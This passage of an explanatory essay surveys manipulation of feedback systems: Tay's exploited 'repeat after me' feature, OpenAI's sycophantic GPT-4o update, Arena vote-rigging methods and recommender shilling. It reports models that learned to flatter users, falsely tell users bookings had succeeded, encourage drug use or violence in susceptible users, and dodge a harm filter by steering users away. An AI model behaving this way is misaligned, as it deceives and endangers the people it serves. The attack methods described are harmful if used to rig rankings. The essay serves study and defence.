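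Microsoft's statements did not settle what caused Tay's inappropriate responses. On 24 March it told Business Insider that Tay gave some of them "as it learns". A spokesperson that same day blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). The next day Microsoft wrote on its official blog that it had filtered and stress-tested Tay, but that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability. As Thomas complained, Microsoft did not acknowledge in the post that the vulnerability was the "repeat after me" feature.

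If the feature was a fixed rule, then one user could make Tay post anything, and the crowd only increased the number of offensive tweets. All of Tay's followers could read those tweets, but its answers to other people's questions stayed the same. Tay is probably the most famous example of data poisoning, but it is a poor one because most of the incident did not involve a change to a shared model.

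Thomas also quotes a programmer whose small chatbot had turned "casually racist" a day or two after going live. The programmer traced this to one especially vitriolic user and left the bot running. Over the next few months, as it learned from other people, the racism became much rarer but never quite disappeared. This is only an anecdote from an internet forum, but it describes a bot actually learning from its users, and it fits the idea that other users' input dilutes one user's influence.

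### An update that made ChatGPT flatter people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, favouring responses that pleased users over honest ones. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out within days and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explained that, during reinforcement learning, the company scores each answer with several reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main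 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new signal can do this without any change to the old one. Suppose the ratings get a weight of $w$ and the main signal gets the rest. If a frank answer beats a flattering one by $a$ points on the main signal and loses by $b$ points on the ratings, its overall lead is

$$D = (1 - w)\,a - w\,b$$

The frank answer scores lower once $w$ exceeds $a/(a+b)$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, that threshold is 25%. The frank answer leads by 0.6 points at a weight of 10% and trails by 0.2 at 30%. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and its training is more complicated than this example, but the example shows how a modest increase in the weight of ratings could reverse which answers the training favours.

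Besides incorporating user ratings, the update changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem when they were combined. It said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift, which is a weaker claim than saying that the ratings caused it.

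No group organised this. People clicked for their own reasons, and by the definition used here they supplied honest data. But errors in honest ratings cancel out only when they are independent. If a few million people each slightly prefer answers that agree with them, adding more such people measures that preference more precisely but doesn't remove the bias towards flattery. An attacker who wanted the same result would not have had to outweigh the honest ratings, because those ratings already favoured it.

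### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with that of people using the old one. The users with the new model seemed to like it.

This test was badly suited to the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model trained to get approval will usually do well on a test that measures approval. The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, some of whom thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

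OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The reversal was fairly easy because OpenAI still had the old weights and the change was obvious. Users would be much less likely to notice and report a false fact about an obscure subject or a backdoor with a secret trigger.

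Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. This might catch mistakes like the one in April, but organised users could also find it easier to fill a small group that anyone can volunteer for, depending on how OpenAI selects the volunteers.

### When 2% of users reward bad advice

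Flattery appealed to users in general, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied what happens when only a few users reward harmful answers, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used language models to simulate users. After each conversation, the simulated user rated the answers from 1 to 10. The team counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on them with KTO, and repeated the process with new conversations. Repetition matters because a slightly worse answer that earns a good rating in one round becomes the starting point for the next.

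At first, every simulated user could be won over by harmful means, and the model learned to use them within a few rounds. In one setting, it had to book tickets with software that always failed, and the users couldn't see the error. It learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. When users asked whether to try something risky, such as gambling, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.

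The team then made most of the users harder to exploit in a therapy-like setting. Each conversation came with a short profile of the user, like notes from a chatbot's memory feature. The profiles of susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. These users gave high ratings when it encouraged whatever they were tempted to do, including drug use, theft and violence, while the others preferred responsible advice.

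Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the rest sensible advice, and the effect showed little sign of fading. It also did this when profiles didn't describe users as gullible, so it could use other differences to tell the two groups apart. When a trained model wrote out its reasoning first, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

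Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor that arises without an attacker, with the user's profile as the trigger. Ratings from the other 98% of users didn't dilute the effect because those users had different profiles. The way the team selected conversations for training may also have increased the susceptible users' influence. Their published procedure ranks all the conversations together and keeps the top 6.25% as positive examples. If the susceptible users gave the highest ratings, 2% of the users could have supplied up to 32% of the positive examples. A small group could gain outsized influence over a real product in a similar way if its members often click the rating buttons and most other people never do.

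Common safety measures worked poorly. When the team mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, the harmful behaviour fell only a little. They also used another model to remove conversations it judged harmful. This stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. OpenAI's planned sycophancy tests might therefore miss a model that behaves badly only with certain people.

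The experiment had no real users, and some of its conditions were artificial, such as the booking software that never worked. The learning rate was four times what KTO's designers recommend. But the same kinds of behaviour appeared in models from another family, Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters, so they were not limited to one small model.

For a product the size of ChatGPT in 2025, 2% of weekly users would have been 10 million people. No ordinary campaign could recruit that many, although only users who discuss the relevant subject and rate the answers would count. The result is better evidence about the effects of a weakness that many users share than about what a small coordinated group could do. Williams and colleagues suggest that users could deliberately train a model to behave harmfully towards anyone with a particular profile, but they did not test how many users this would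 take.

### A habit that spread from one personality

A more recent case at OpenAI involved a reward the company had designed itself. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and similar creatures far more often after the release of GPT-5.1. This happened because the reward, which was used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality, accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and further training spread the habit to other responses.

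In Williams's experiment, the harmful advice stayed confined to the susceptible users, whereas the goblin references in OpenAI's models spread more widely. A likely reason is that the other simulated users gave harmful advice low ratings, while nothing in OpenAI's training penalised an occasional goblin reference. If so, honest feedback can confine a planted habit to some of a model's users without removing it, and a habit that nobody minds can spread to everyone.

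The goblins were also harder to remove than the flattery. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company retired the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, deleted the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and the new model used these words even more often, although it never had that personality. Restoring an old version therefore doesn't help much if the next one has already learned from the same material.

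### Ratings in current products

OpenAI kept using ratings after the April 2025 episode. In its first account of the episode, it described thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one of the ways it teaches models to apply its principles, and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The policies described earlier also let OpenAI and Anthropic train on consumers' conversations.

OpenAI also uses users' reactions to look for faults in its models. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to study how users respond, to detect and diagnose misbehaviour that earlier tests missed. A dishonest complaint could waste investigators' time, but it would not change the model's weights unless OpenAI acted on it.

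None of these incidents is a confirmed case of an organised group changing a deployed model by rating its answers. Tay's attackers were organised, but they mainly exploited a command. GPT-4o changed partly because of clicks from users who were not acting together. Hillel and colleagues, who carried out such an attack in the laboratory, call deliberate manipulation of the feedback loop under-explored. Outsiders would struggle to recognise a real attack, because they can see a chatbot's answers but not who rated them. OpenAI mentioned no check for coordinated ratings in either account of the April update.

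## Rigging the votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where the public votes on which AI model answers better. OpenAI keeps its users' ratings private, but Chatbot Arena has released large sets of its votes. Researchers can therefore add dishonest votes to the real ones on their own computers and see how the ranking changes.

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023, was later renamed LMArena, and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, and two anonymous models picked at random answer it. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, then sees the models' names. The site turns the votes into a score for each model and ranks the models by score.

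*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 5 million votes on the text leaderboard and about 100,000 each on some of the specialised ones, such as those for code and search. The rankings affect which models people choose and which companies attract money. Investors valued the company that runs the site at $1.7 billion in January 2026. People also bet on the rankings through the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, which have offered contracts on which company will be on top at a given date. Someone could therefore profit from a false ranking without having a model of their own. In 2025 a Reddit user claimed to have rigged votes for this purpose, but others disputed the claim and nobody seems to have verified it.

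### From votes to scores

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that turns people's preferences into scores for training chatbots. Written with the constants that Arena uses, the chance that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two models' scores. If A and B are the only models and A wins 60 of 100 votes, the best-fitting scores give A a 60% chance of winning. That corresponds to a gap of $400 \log_{10}(60/40)$, or about 70 points. Only the gaps matter, so the site fixes the score of one model and measures the others from it.

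The score gaps between top-ranked models are small. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. By the formula, that win rate corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or 3 points per place on average, so an attacker who raises a model's score by 10 points can move it up several places.

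With more than two models, a computer searches for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. Leaving ties aside, the formula then predicts as many wins for each model as it actually has. Each score therefore depends on the others. If extra votes raise one model's score, the formula predicts fewer wins for every model that has faced it, so their scores have to rise until the predictions match the record again.

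A vote between two models can therefore change the rank of a third. Suppose A, B and C are tied, with 100 votes for each pair split evenly, and someone adds ten votes for C over B. C's score is now about 11 points above A's, and B's is about 11 points below A's, so A has overtaken B although none of the new votes involved A. An attacker who wants A to win can keep C from overtaking it by choosing a C that starts too far below A for a few points to matter.

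### Recognising the model behind an answer

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names so that people can't simply vote for a favourite. Yangsibo Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested how well this works on 22 models. They could identify a model more than 90% of the time by asking it who it was. Asking wouldn't help much on the real site, which discards votes when an answer contains a model's name.

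Models also differ in their choice of words. The team collected 50 answers from each model to the same request and trained a simple classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on how often each word appeared. With well-chosen requests, the classifier could tell a target model from the others with more than 95% accuracy for most models. Using only the length of the answer still worked clearly better than chance. The target model's developer could identify it even more easily, by recording everything the model writes and looking for a match.

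The team then simulated an attack on 1.67 million real votes covering 129 models. The attacker votes for the target whenever the classifier recognises it, and otherwise leaves without voting. The table shows how much work it took to raise four models that were on the leaderboard at the time.

| Model | Votes it already had | Change in rank | Votes for the target | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
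| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20,071 | second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o | 77,509 | third to first | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama 13B | 2,443 | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An interaction is any request the attacker submits, whether or not a vote follows. There are about 65 times as many interactions as votes because the target model rarely comes up. If the site picks two of 129 models at random, the target appears in about 1.6% of pairs.

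The vote counts in the table are probably too low. One of 129 models should appear about 698 times in 45,000 random pairs, which almost exactly matches the table's 696 votes. But the team assumed that the classifier would raise a false alarm 5% of the time, which should add more than 2,000 mistaken votes. The number of interactions is therefore a better measure of the work involved. Visitors in the dataset cast an average of 3.5 votes each, so 45,000 interactions equal the votes of about 13,000 ordinary visitors.

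The 696 votes equal 0.04% of the whole dataset but 3.5% of the votes Gemini already had. For Claude, the 3,127 votes equal 6.6%. The lowest-ranked model needed the fewest votes, but they equal 16% of its previous total. A newly released model may be the easiest target, because it has few votes and the site shows it more often.

### The price of accounts and actions

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues also estimated what such an attack would cost. Their formula is

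$$c = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

$N$ is the number of actions the attack requires, and $m$ is the number one account can perform before the site stops it. The brackets round $N/m$ up to a whole number of accounts. The three costs are the price of each account, the price of each action and the one-time price of the classifier.

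On a site with no defences, an attacker can do everything from one account at almost no cost per action, so the classifier is the only significant expense. The team estimated its cost at $440 at most, which paid for answers from 30 models to 200 requests, at about $2.20 per request. Arena already had some defences, so the $440 figure does not represent the cost of attacking the real site.

Each defence raises a term in the formula. Requiring visitors to log in with a phone number or an established social media account raises $c_{\text{account}}$. Limiting activity lowers $m$, so an attacker needs more accounts. At 100 actions per account, 45,000 interactions take 450 accounts, and at ten they take 4,500. Using multiple accounts this way would be a Sybil attack of the kind Douceur described. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle to stop automated programs, raises $c_{\text{action}}$.

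The site could also ignore votes on requests that someone has used before. If a classifier works only for the request it was trained on, the attacker would then need a new one for every request. At $2.20 per classifier, 45,000 interactions would cost $99,000, and moving Claude from fifth place to first would cost about $453,000.

Another defence is to flag accounts with unusual votes. The team calculated how probable each account's votes would be for an ordinary visitor and compared the result with simulated ordinary accounts. They flagged an account if fewer than 1% of the simulated accounts had votes as improbable. This caught attackers who voted at random on pairs that didn't include the target model, but missed those who followed the public ranking on such pairs, because most honest visitors roughly agree with that ranking. The site could try to catch these attackers by publishing slightly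 altered scores and looking for accounts whose votes match the alterations, but honest readers would then see a less accurate leaderboard.

The team told Arena about the problem in August 2024 and worked on defences with its staff, some of whom are co-authors of the paper. Arena already used bot protection, limits on activity and detection of malicious users, and by January 2025 it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. At that time, it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. The researchers accept that none of these defences would reliably stop a rich attacker who hired real people to vote.

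### Voting on every pair

An attacker who votes only for one target model can't use about 98% of the pairs, because the target isn't in them. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses every pair. The attacker guesses the identity of both models and casts whichever vote most helps the target, even if the target isn't in the pair. Usually, the vote helps the target catch up with the model ranked one place above it.

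The team tested this on 1.7 million real votes, setting aside a tenth of them to represent other visitors' votes. They first assumed that the attacker always knows which models are answering. With 20,000 added votes, the targets rose about ten places on average, compared with four with the older method of voting only on pairs that included the target. A model in 92nd place rose five places with 5,000 votes and 22 with 50,000, compared with one and 13 with the older method. Even when the target never appeared in the new pairs, the attacker could raise it five or six places.

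Min's team counts every pair the attacker takes part in as a vote, whereas Yangsibo Huang's team calls each of these an interaction. Min's 5,000 votes are therefore comparable to the 45,000 interactions that moved a model from second place to first in Huang's study, not to the 696 votes. The targets also differ, since a model in 92nd place has many close neighbours to overtake. Min's team mentions "only hundreds of new votes" in its summary, but its main results use between 5,000 and 50,000.

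Honest votes cast during the attack gave little protection. Adding 100,000 of them reduced the attacker's gain by about one place in the ranking on average. They mostly agreed with the scores that earlier votes had produced, and they increased the total number of votes by less than a tenth.

The attacker's mistakes mattered more. When half of the new pairs remained anonymous, the gain fell from about ten places to between four and six. Min and colleagues trained a classifier on 25 models, and it identified the right one about 79% of the time on requests it had not seen before. Ignoring repeated requests is therefore a weaker defence, because the attacker doesn't have to train a new classifier for each new request. But the real site has far more than 25 models, and telling them apart would be harder.

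The team also tried discarding votes that went strongly against the existing scores. The strictest version reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven, but it would also discard honest votes whenever a weak model happened to give the better answer.

### Two votes for first place

First place sometimes depends on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Jenny Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores to confirm that the order changed.

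Removing just two of 57,477 past votes from Chatbot Arena (0.003%) changed which model ranked first. Two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied for the top spot. The second-placed version took the lead when two votes it had lost, one to the model in 43rd place and one to the model in 45th, were removed.

These votes were so influential because their results were improbable. An improbable result moves the scores more than an expected one, as in direct preference optimization.

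An attacker can't delete other people's votes, and the researchers chose which two to remove with full knowledge of the data. Adding two equally surprising defeats for the leader would probably have had much the same effect, but an attacker would have to wait for those pairs of models to come up. The result also concerns two nearly equal models, so visitors lost little by seeing them in the wrong order. They would lose more if the companies, the press or people with money on the outcome treated first place as meaningful.

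Jenny Huang and colleagues had to remove more votes to change the leader on other leaderboards. It took 28 of 29,845 votes on one for models that can read images, 18 of 10,501 on one for web design, and 92 of 3,355 (2.7%) on MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. They suggest that MT-bench's leader was harder to change because the questions and judges were better. MT-bench also compared only six models, which probably left wider gaps between them.

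### Extra models and well-chosen questions

A ranking can be changed by adding models or choosing questions, as well as by voting dishonestly. Fleisig and colleagues tested these methods using about 100,000 real votes on 55 models. They started from election theory. Some voting rules, such as taking the median, resist a few extreme votes, but Bradley–Terry scores behave much like a Borda count, in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate gets one point for each rival ranked below it. Supporters of one candidate can therefore help it by voting dishonestly about others or by nominating extra candidates.

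The first experiments added up to 10,000 dishonest votes, about 10% of the total. Calculating the best vote for each pair raised one model by 20 places, and 23 of the 55 models rose by more than ten. A much simpler rule, voting for the target if it is present and otherwise for the weaker model, gained up to 15 places and worked better for models near the top. Both results assume that the attacker knows which models are answering. In the study's own tests, guesses about which model was answering were right more than 80% of the time for most open models but only 40–50% of the time for commercial ones.

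In the second attack, which the team calls strategic nomination, the attacker submits extra copies of an opponent that the target model beats unusually often but its rivals do not. This gives the target's best match-up more weight. Ten copies raised one model from 19th place to fourth, though most models gained between one and seven places. This attack is available only to people who can enter models, not to ordinary visitors.

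In the third attack, strategic prompting, the attacker asks questions in an area where the target model does well and votes for whichever answer is better. In the simulation, where the area was a language, questions in Hungarian raised one model from 33rd place to 18th, and some models gained places with as few as 500 added questions. A site would have trouble detecting this, because each vote is honest and the mix of languages changes anyway. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Russian questions grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

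The gains from choosing a language may be exaggerated, though. The team picked the best language for each model, including languages with as few as 20 recorded votes, and then added copies of those votes. Some models had probably just been lucky in a small sample and might not do as well on new questions in that language. The gains also tended to be larger in languages with fewer recorded votes, as one would expect if luck played a part. A second test divided questions by features such as creativity and mathematics instead, and still produced gains of up to 14 places.

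Combining extra models with chosen questions raised one model by 45 places, almost the whole length of the leaderboard, but only nine models gained more than ten places.

As a defence against extra models, Fleisig and colleagues propose giving less weight to wins by weak models. Their harmonic method first ranks the models by how often they win, and then gives each win by the model at rank $r$ the weight

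$$w = (1 - \beta) + \frac{\beta}{r}$$

With $\beta = 0$, every win counts equally, as it does now. With $\beta = 0.75$, a win by the second-ranked model has a weight of 0.625, and a win by the tenth has a weight of 0.325. This weighting reduced the largest gain from 15 places to eight but slightly raised the average gain, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Setting $\beta$ to 1 raised the average gain further, to 4.39 places. The method also changes the ranking when nobody is cheating.

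Real elections offer some support. The Pacific island states of Kiribati and Nauru use related voting rules, the ordinary Borda count in Kiribati and the harmonic version in Nauru. Fleisig's team cites political scientists who found both kinds of manipulation effective in Kiribati and much less so in Nauru.

### Whether more votes make rigging harder

The number of dishonest votes needed grows with the number of honest ones. When Fleisig and colleagues varied their dataset from a quarter of its size to double, the same percentage of dishonest votes produced about the same gain. A gain of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes out of 100,000. At that rate, the same gain could take up to 100,000 votes on the text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million. The simulations with 1.67 million votes fit this fairly well, since 45,000 interactions are 2.7% of the total.

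This result follows partly from how the team built the larger datasets, by drawing repeatedly from the same votes. The gaps between the models stayed roughly the same, so the number of votes needed has to grow in proportion to the dataset. If B beats A by 52 votes to 48, five more votes for A reverse the order, but if B wins by 52,000 to 48,000, it takes just over 4,000.

When two models are equally good, the gap between them is only luck, and it shrinks as a share of the votes as more come in. After $n$ votes between them, one typically leads by about $0.8\sqrt{n}$ votes, or eight votes out of 100 and 800 out of a million. The number of votes an attacker needs to overtake an equally good model therefore grows only with the square root of the total. More votes protect a good model's lead over a poor one much better than they protect the order of two similar models.

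The researchers simulated all these attacks by adding or removing votes in copies of the data, not in the live ranking. The simulations show how much such changes can shift the ranking under the scoring formula, but not how many dishonest votes would get past Arena's defences.

### Many entries from one company

AI companies can also improve their ranks without manipulating votes. Singh and colleagues, many of whom work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, examined data on 2 million votes. They found that Arena let some companies test several unnamed versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google had ten between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

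The highest of several scores is partly luck, because each score includes some random error. On average, it overstates the true skill of the model that got it. The team tested this on the live site by entering two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error overlapped, so chance could explain the difference, but a company could still have published the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

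With margins of error like these, about 20 points either way, the top-ranked of 27 identical copies should score about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues simulated larger gains, but they report the size inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Their simulated versions also differed in real quality, so part of the gain came from choosing a better model. That part isn't misleading if the company releases the model it chose, and only the part due to luck makes the ranking less accurate.

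Hays and colleagues studied identical copies of a model that appear openly on the leaderboard. Each copy gets its own votes, and so its own chance of a lucky score. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, some models gained seven or more places from one extra copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with few votes per pair, because luck matters more there. Unlike strategic nomination, copying works even if people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly.

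Under their remedy, each company ranks its own models in advance. If a model scores higher than one the company ranked above it, the site lowers its score to match. Suppose a company enters two copies of a model and ranks the first one higher. If they score 1,050 and 1,070, the site lowers the second to 1,050. The company's best score is always that of the copy it ranked first, so the second copy gives it no extra chance at a high score. The site doesn't need to find out which models are copies. The scores can be wrong if a company misjudges its own models, so a variant ignores the company's ranking wherever the votes clearly separate two models.

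Private testing does not have to distort the ranking either, if the site counts only votes cast after the release. Singh's team wanted stricter rules, with a public limit on the number of private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked the researchers and said it planned improvements, but it disputed parts of their criticism and rejected one claim as unsupported by evidence. Singh's team had complained that models from Google and OpenAI appeared up to ten times as often as some others. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest laboratories often have several of the best models.

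### How the votes reach the models

Arena votes can influence shared models, even though the leaderboard is not one itself. One way is by affecting which version of a model a company releases. Developers often finish with several candidates that are good at different things, and Singh and colleagues argue that a clear lead on the leaderboard can determine which one they choose. If so, everyone who uses the product gets the version that Arena's visitors preferred.

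Companies can also tune a model for the voters. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were puzzled because they found it worse than lower-ranked models. Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", from the one that users could get. The voters' taste shaped this entry, but its effect on the public version is unclear. Arena said that it had helped Meta with testing before the release, as it had many other developers.

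The third way is to train a model on data from Arena. When Arena sends a visitor's request to a model on a company's own servers, the company can keep the request. Developers whose models run elsewhere may ask for a fifth of the data about their models, including the votes. Singh's team estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data, respectively, while the developers of 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) had together received 29.7%.

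To measure the effect of training on such data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model three times on the same number of examples, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Arena. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% version won 42.7% and the 70% version won 49.9%. On a general knowledge test, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively. The Arena data therefore made the model much better at the kind of request that Arena's visitors send, but not more knowledgeable.

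The experiment used about 166,000 examples, so the largest share was about 116,000. It doesn't show how much a few hundred examples would matter, and it didn't separate the effect of the votes from that of the requests and answers. The requests alone can be useful to a developer because many are repeated, with 7.3% of those from December 2024 appearing again word for word in January. Someone who floods the site with questions in one area could therefore affect what developers train for as well as the ranking. Fleisig and colleagues add that the bias would carry over to later tests that reuse those questions.

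No published experiment seems to have trained a model on rigged Arena votes. The 10,000 dishonest votes in Fleisig's simulations would make up about 9% of the enlarged dataset, more than the 5% of comparisons that Rando and Tramèr needed to plant a backdoor. But their attacker wrote requests with a trigger and voted for harmful answers, whereas someone rigging a leaderboard votes for whatever one model writes. A reward model trained on those votes would probably score that model's style higher, and a chatbot trained with it might sound more like the promoted model.

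## Fake profiles in recommender systems

Online shops and film sites use ratings to predict what each customer will like. Unlike a leaderboard, they usually show different people different results, but every prediction draws on the same pool of ratings, so someone who adds false ratings can change what strangers see. Researchers call this shilling. The attacker opens fake accounts and gives each one a profile, which is a list of ratings for many items. Every profile gives the highest rating to a product the attacker wants to promote, or the lowest to one they want to demote. Researchers were publishing on such attacks by 2002, and have studied them for much longer than poisoned chatbots or rigged leaderboards.

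A site that only shows average ratings is fairly hard to manipulate. If an item has $N$ ratings with an average of $m$ stars out of five, raising the average to $t$ takes

$$n = N\,\frac{t - m}{5 - t}$$

five-star ratings. Lifting an item with 20 ratings from an average of 2.5 to an average of 4 takes 30 of them, and an item with 2,000 ratings takes 3,000. In both cases 60% of the final ratings have to be false, so the attacker needs a share of the total.

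### How a fake profile gets extra weight

Most research on shilling concerns collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's rating of an item from the ratings of people with similar tastes. In this invented example, a site predicts how Alice will rate film X.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Film X | Similarity to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | ? | |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
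| Carla | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Dev | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | −1.0 |
| Ella | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | −0.8 |
| Fake profile | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1.0 |

The similarity is the correlation between two people's ratings of the films they have both rated. It is 1 when their ratings rise and fall together and −1 when they move in opposite directions. A simple system ignores people with negative similarity and takes a weighted average of the others:

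$$p = \frac{\sum_v w_v\, r_v}{\sum_v w_v}$$

Here $w_v$ is person $v$'s similarity to Alice and $r_v$ is that person's rating of film X. Without the fake profile, only Ben and Carla count, and the prediction is 2. Adding the fake profile raises the prediction to $(0.8 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 2 + 1.0 \times 5)/2.7$, or about 3.1. Film X's plain average rating rises much less, from 3.0 to 3.4.

The fake profile counts for more than one vote because the system excludes Dev's and Ella's ratings and gives the attacker's more weight than Ben's or Carla's. On a large site the effect can be much greater. A common design uses only the ratings of the 20 people most similar to Alice who have rated the item, so thousands of honest ratings may not affect what she sees. One fake profile can also resemble many people at once.

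Real systems make this somewhat harder. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested a version that reduces the similarity of two people who have rated fewer than 50 of the same films, multiplying it by the number of shared films divided by 50. A profile that shared four films with Alice would keep 8% of its weight. An attacker therefore has to write long profiles, which take more work and are easier to notice.

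### Four ways to fill in a fake profile

Michael O'Mahony and colleagues carried out the first well-known experiments with fake profiles. According to *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, by Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, O'Mahony's group copied complete profiles of real users and added a high rating for the item they wanted to promote. These attacks could push predictions up or down, but they required other people's complete profiles, which an outsider can seldom see. Later researchers looked for attacks that need less information.

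| Attack | Ratings given to other items | What the attacker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | scattered around the site's overall average | the overall average and spread |
| Average | scattered around each item's own average | the average of every item used |
| Bandwagon | the maximum for a few bestsellers, random for the rest | which items are popular |
| Segment | the maximum for a chosen group's favourites, the minimum for the rest | a few of that group's favourites |

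Lam and Riedl, whose research group runs the film recommendation site MovieLens, tested the random and average attacks on nearly a million of the site's ratings, from 7,463 users on 3,404 films. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users and tried to promote 22 films. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and the table gives the average rise in the predicted rating. User-based methods compare people, as in Alice's example, and item-based methods compare items.

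| Method | Attack | 25 fake users | 100 fake users |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| User-based | Average | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| Item-based | Random | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Item-based | Average | 0.36 | 0.47 |

The 25 fake users made up only 0.3% of all users, but each rated all 3,404 films on the site, so together they added about 85,000 ratings, or 8.5% of the number already there. A hundred fake users added about 340,000, more than a third of the existing number. Such accounts would be easy to catch, as Lam and Riedl acknowledge, because hardly any real person rates that many films.

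Customers see a list of recommendations more often than a predicted rating, so Lam and Riedl also counted how many of the 22 films appeared in each user's top 40. The average was 0.57 before the attack. With 100 fake users of the average type, it rose to between 11 and 12, more than a quarter of the list. The same attack, used to demote the films, cut their appearances by 75%.

The target films had between 0 and 2,654 ratings before the attack. For the user-based method, that number was a poor guide to how far a film's predicted rating would move. With a plain average, the most popular films would have been far harder to move than the obscure ones. Popularity still gave some protection in the recommendation lists, where films with few ratings were easier to promote. A seller might gain most by attacking when a product is new, and Lam and Riedl suggest that sites get the first ratings of new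 items from critics or trusted volunteers.

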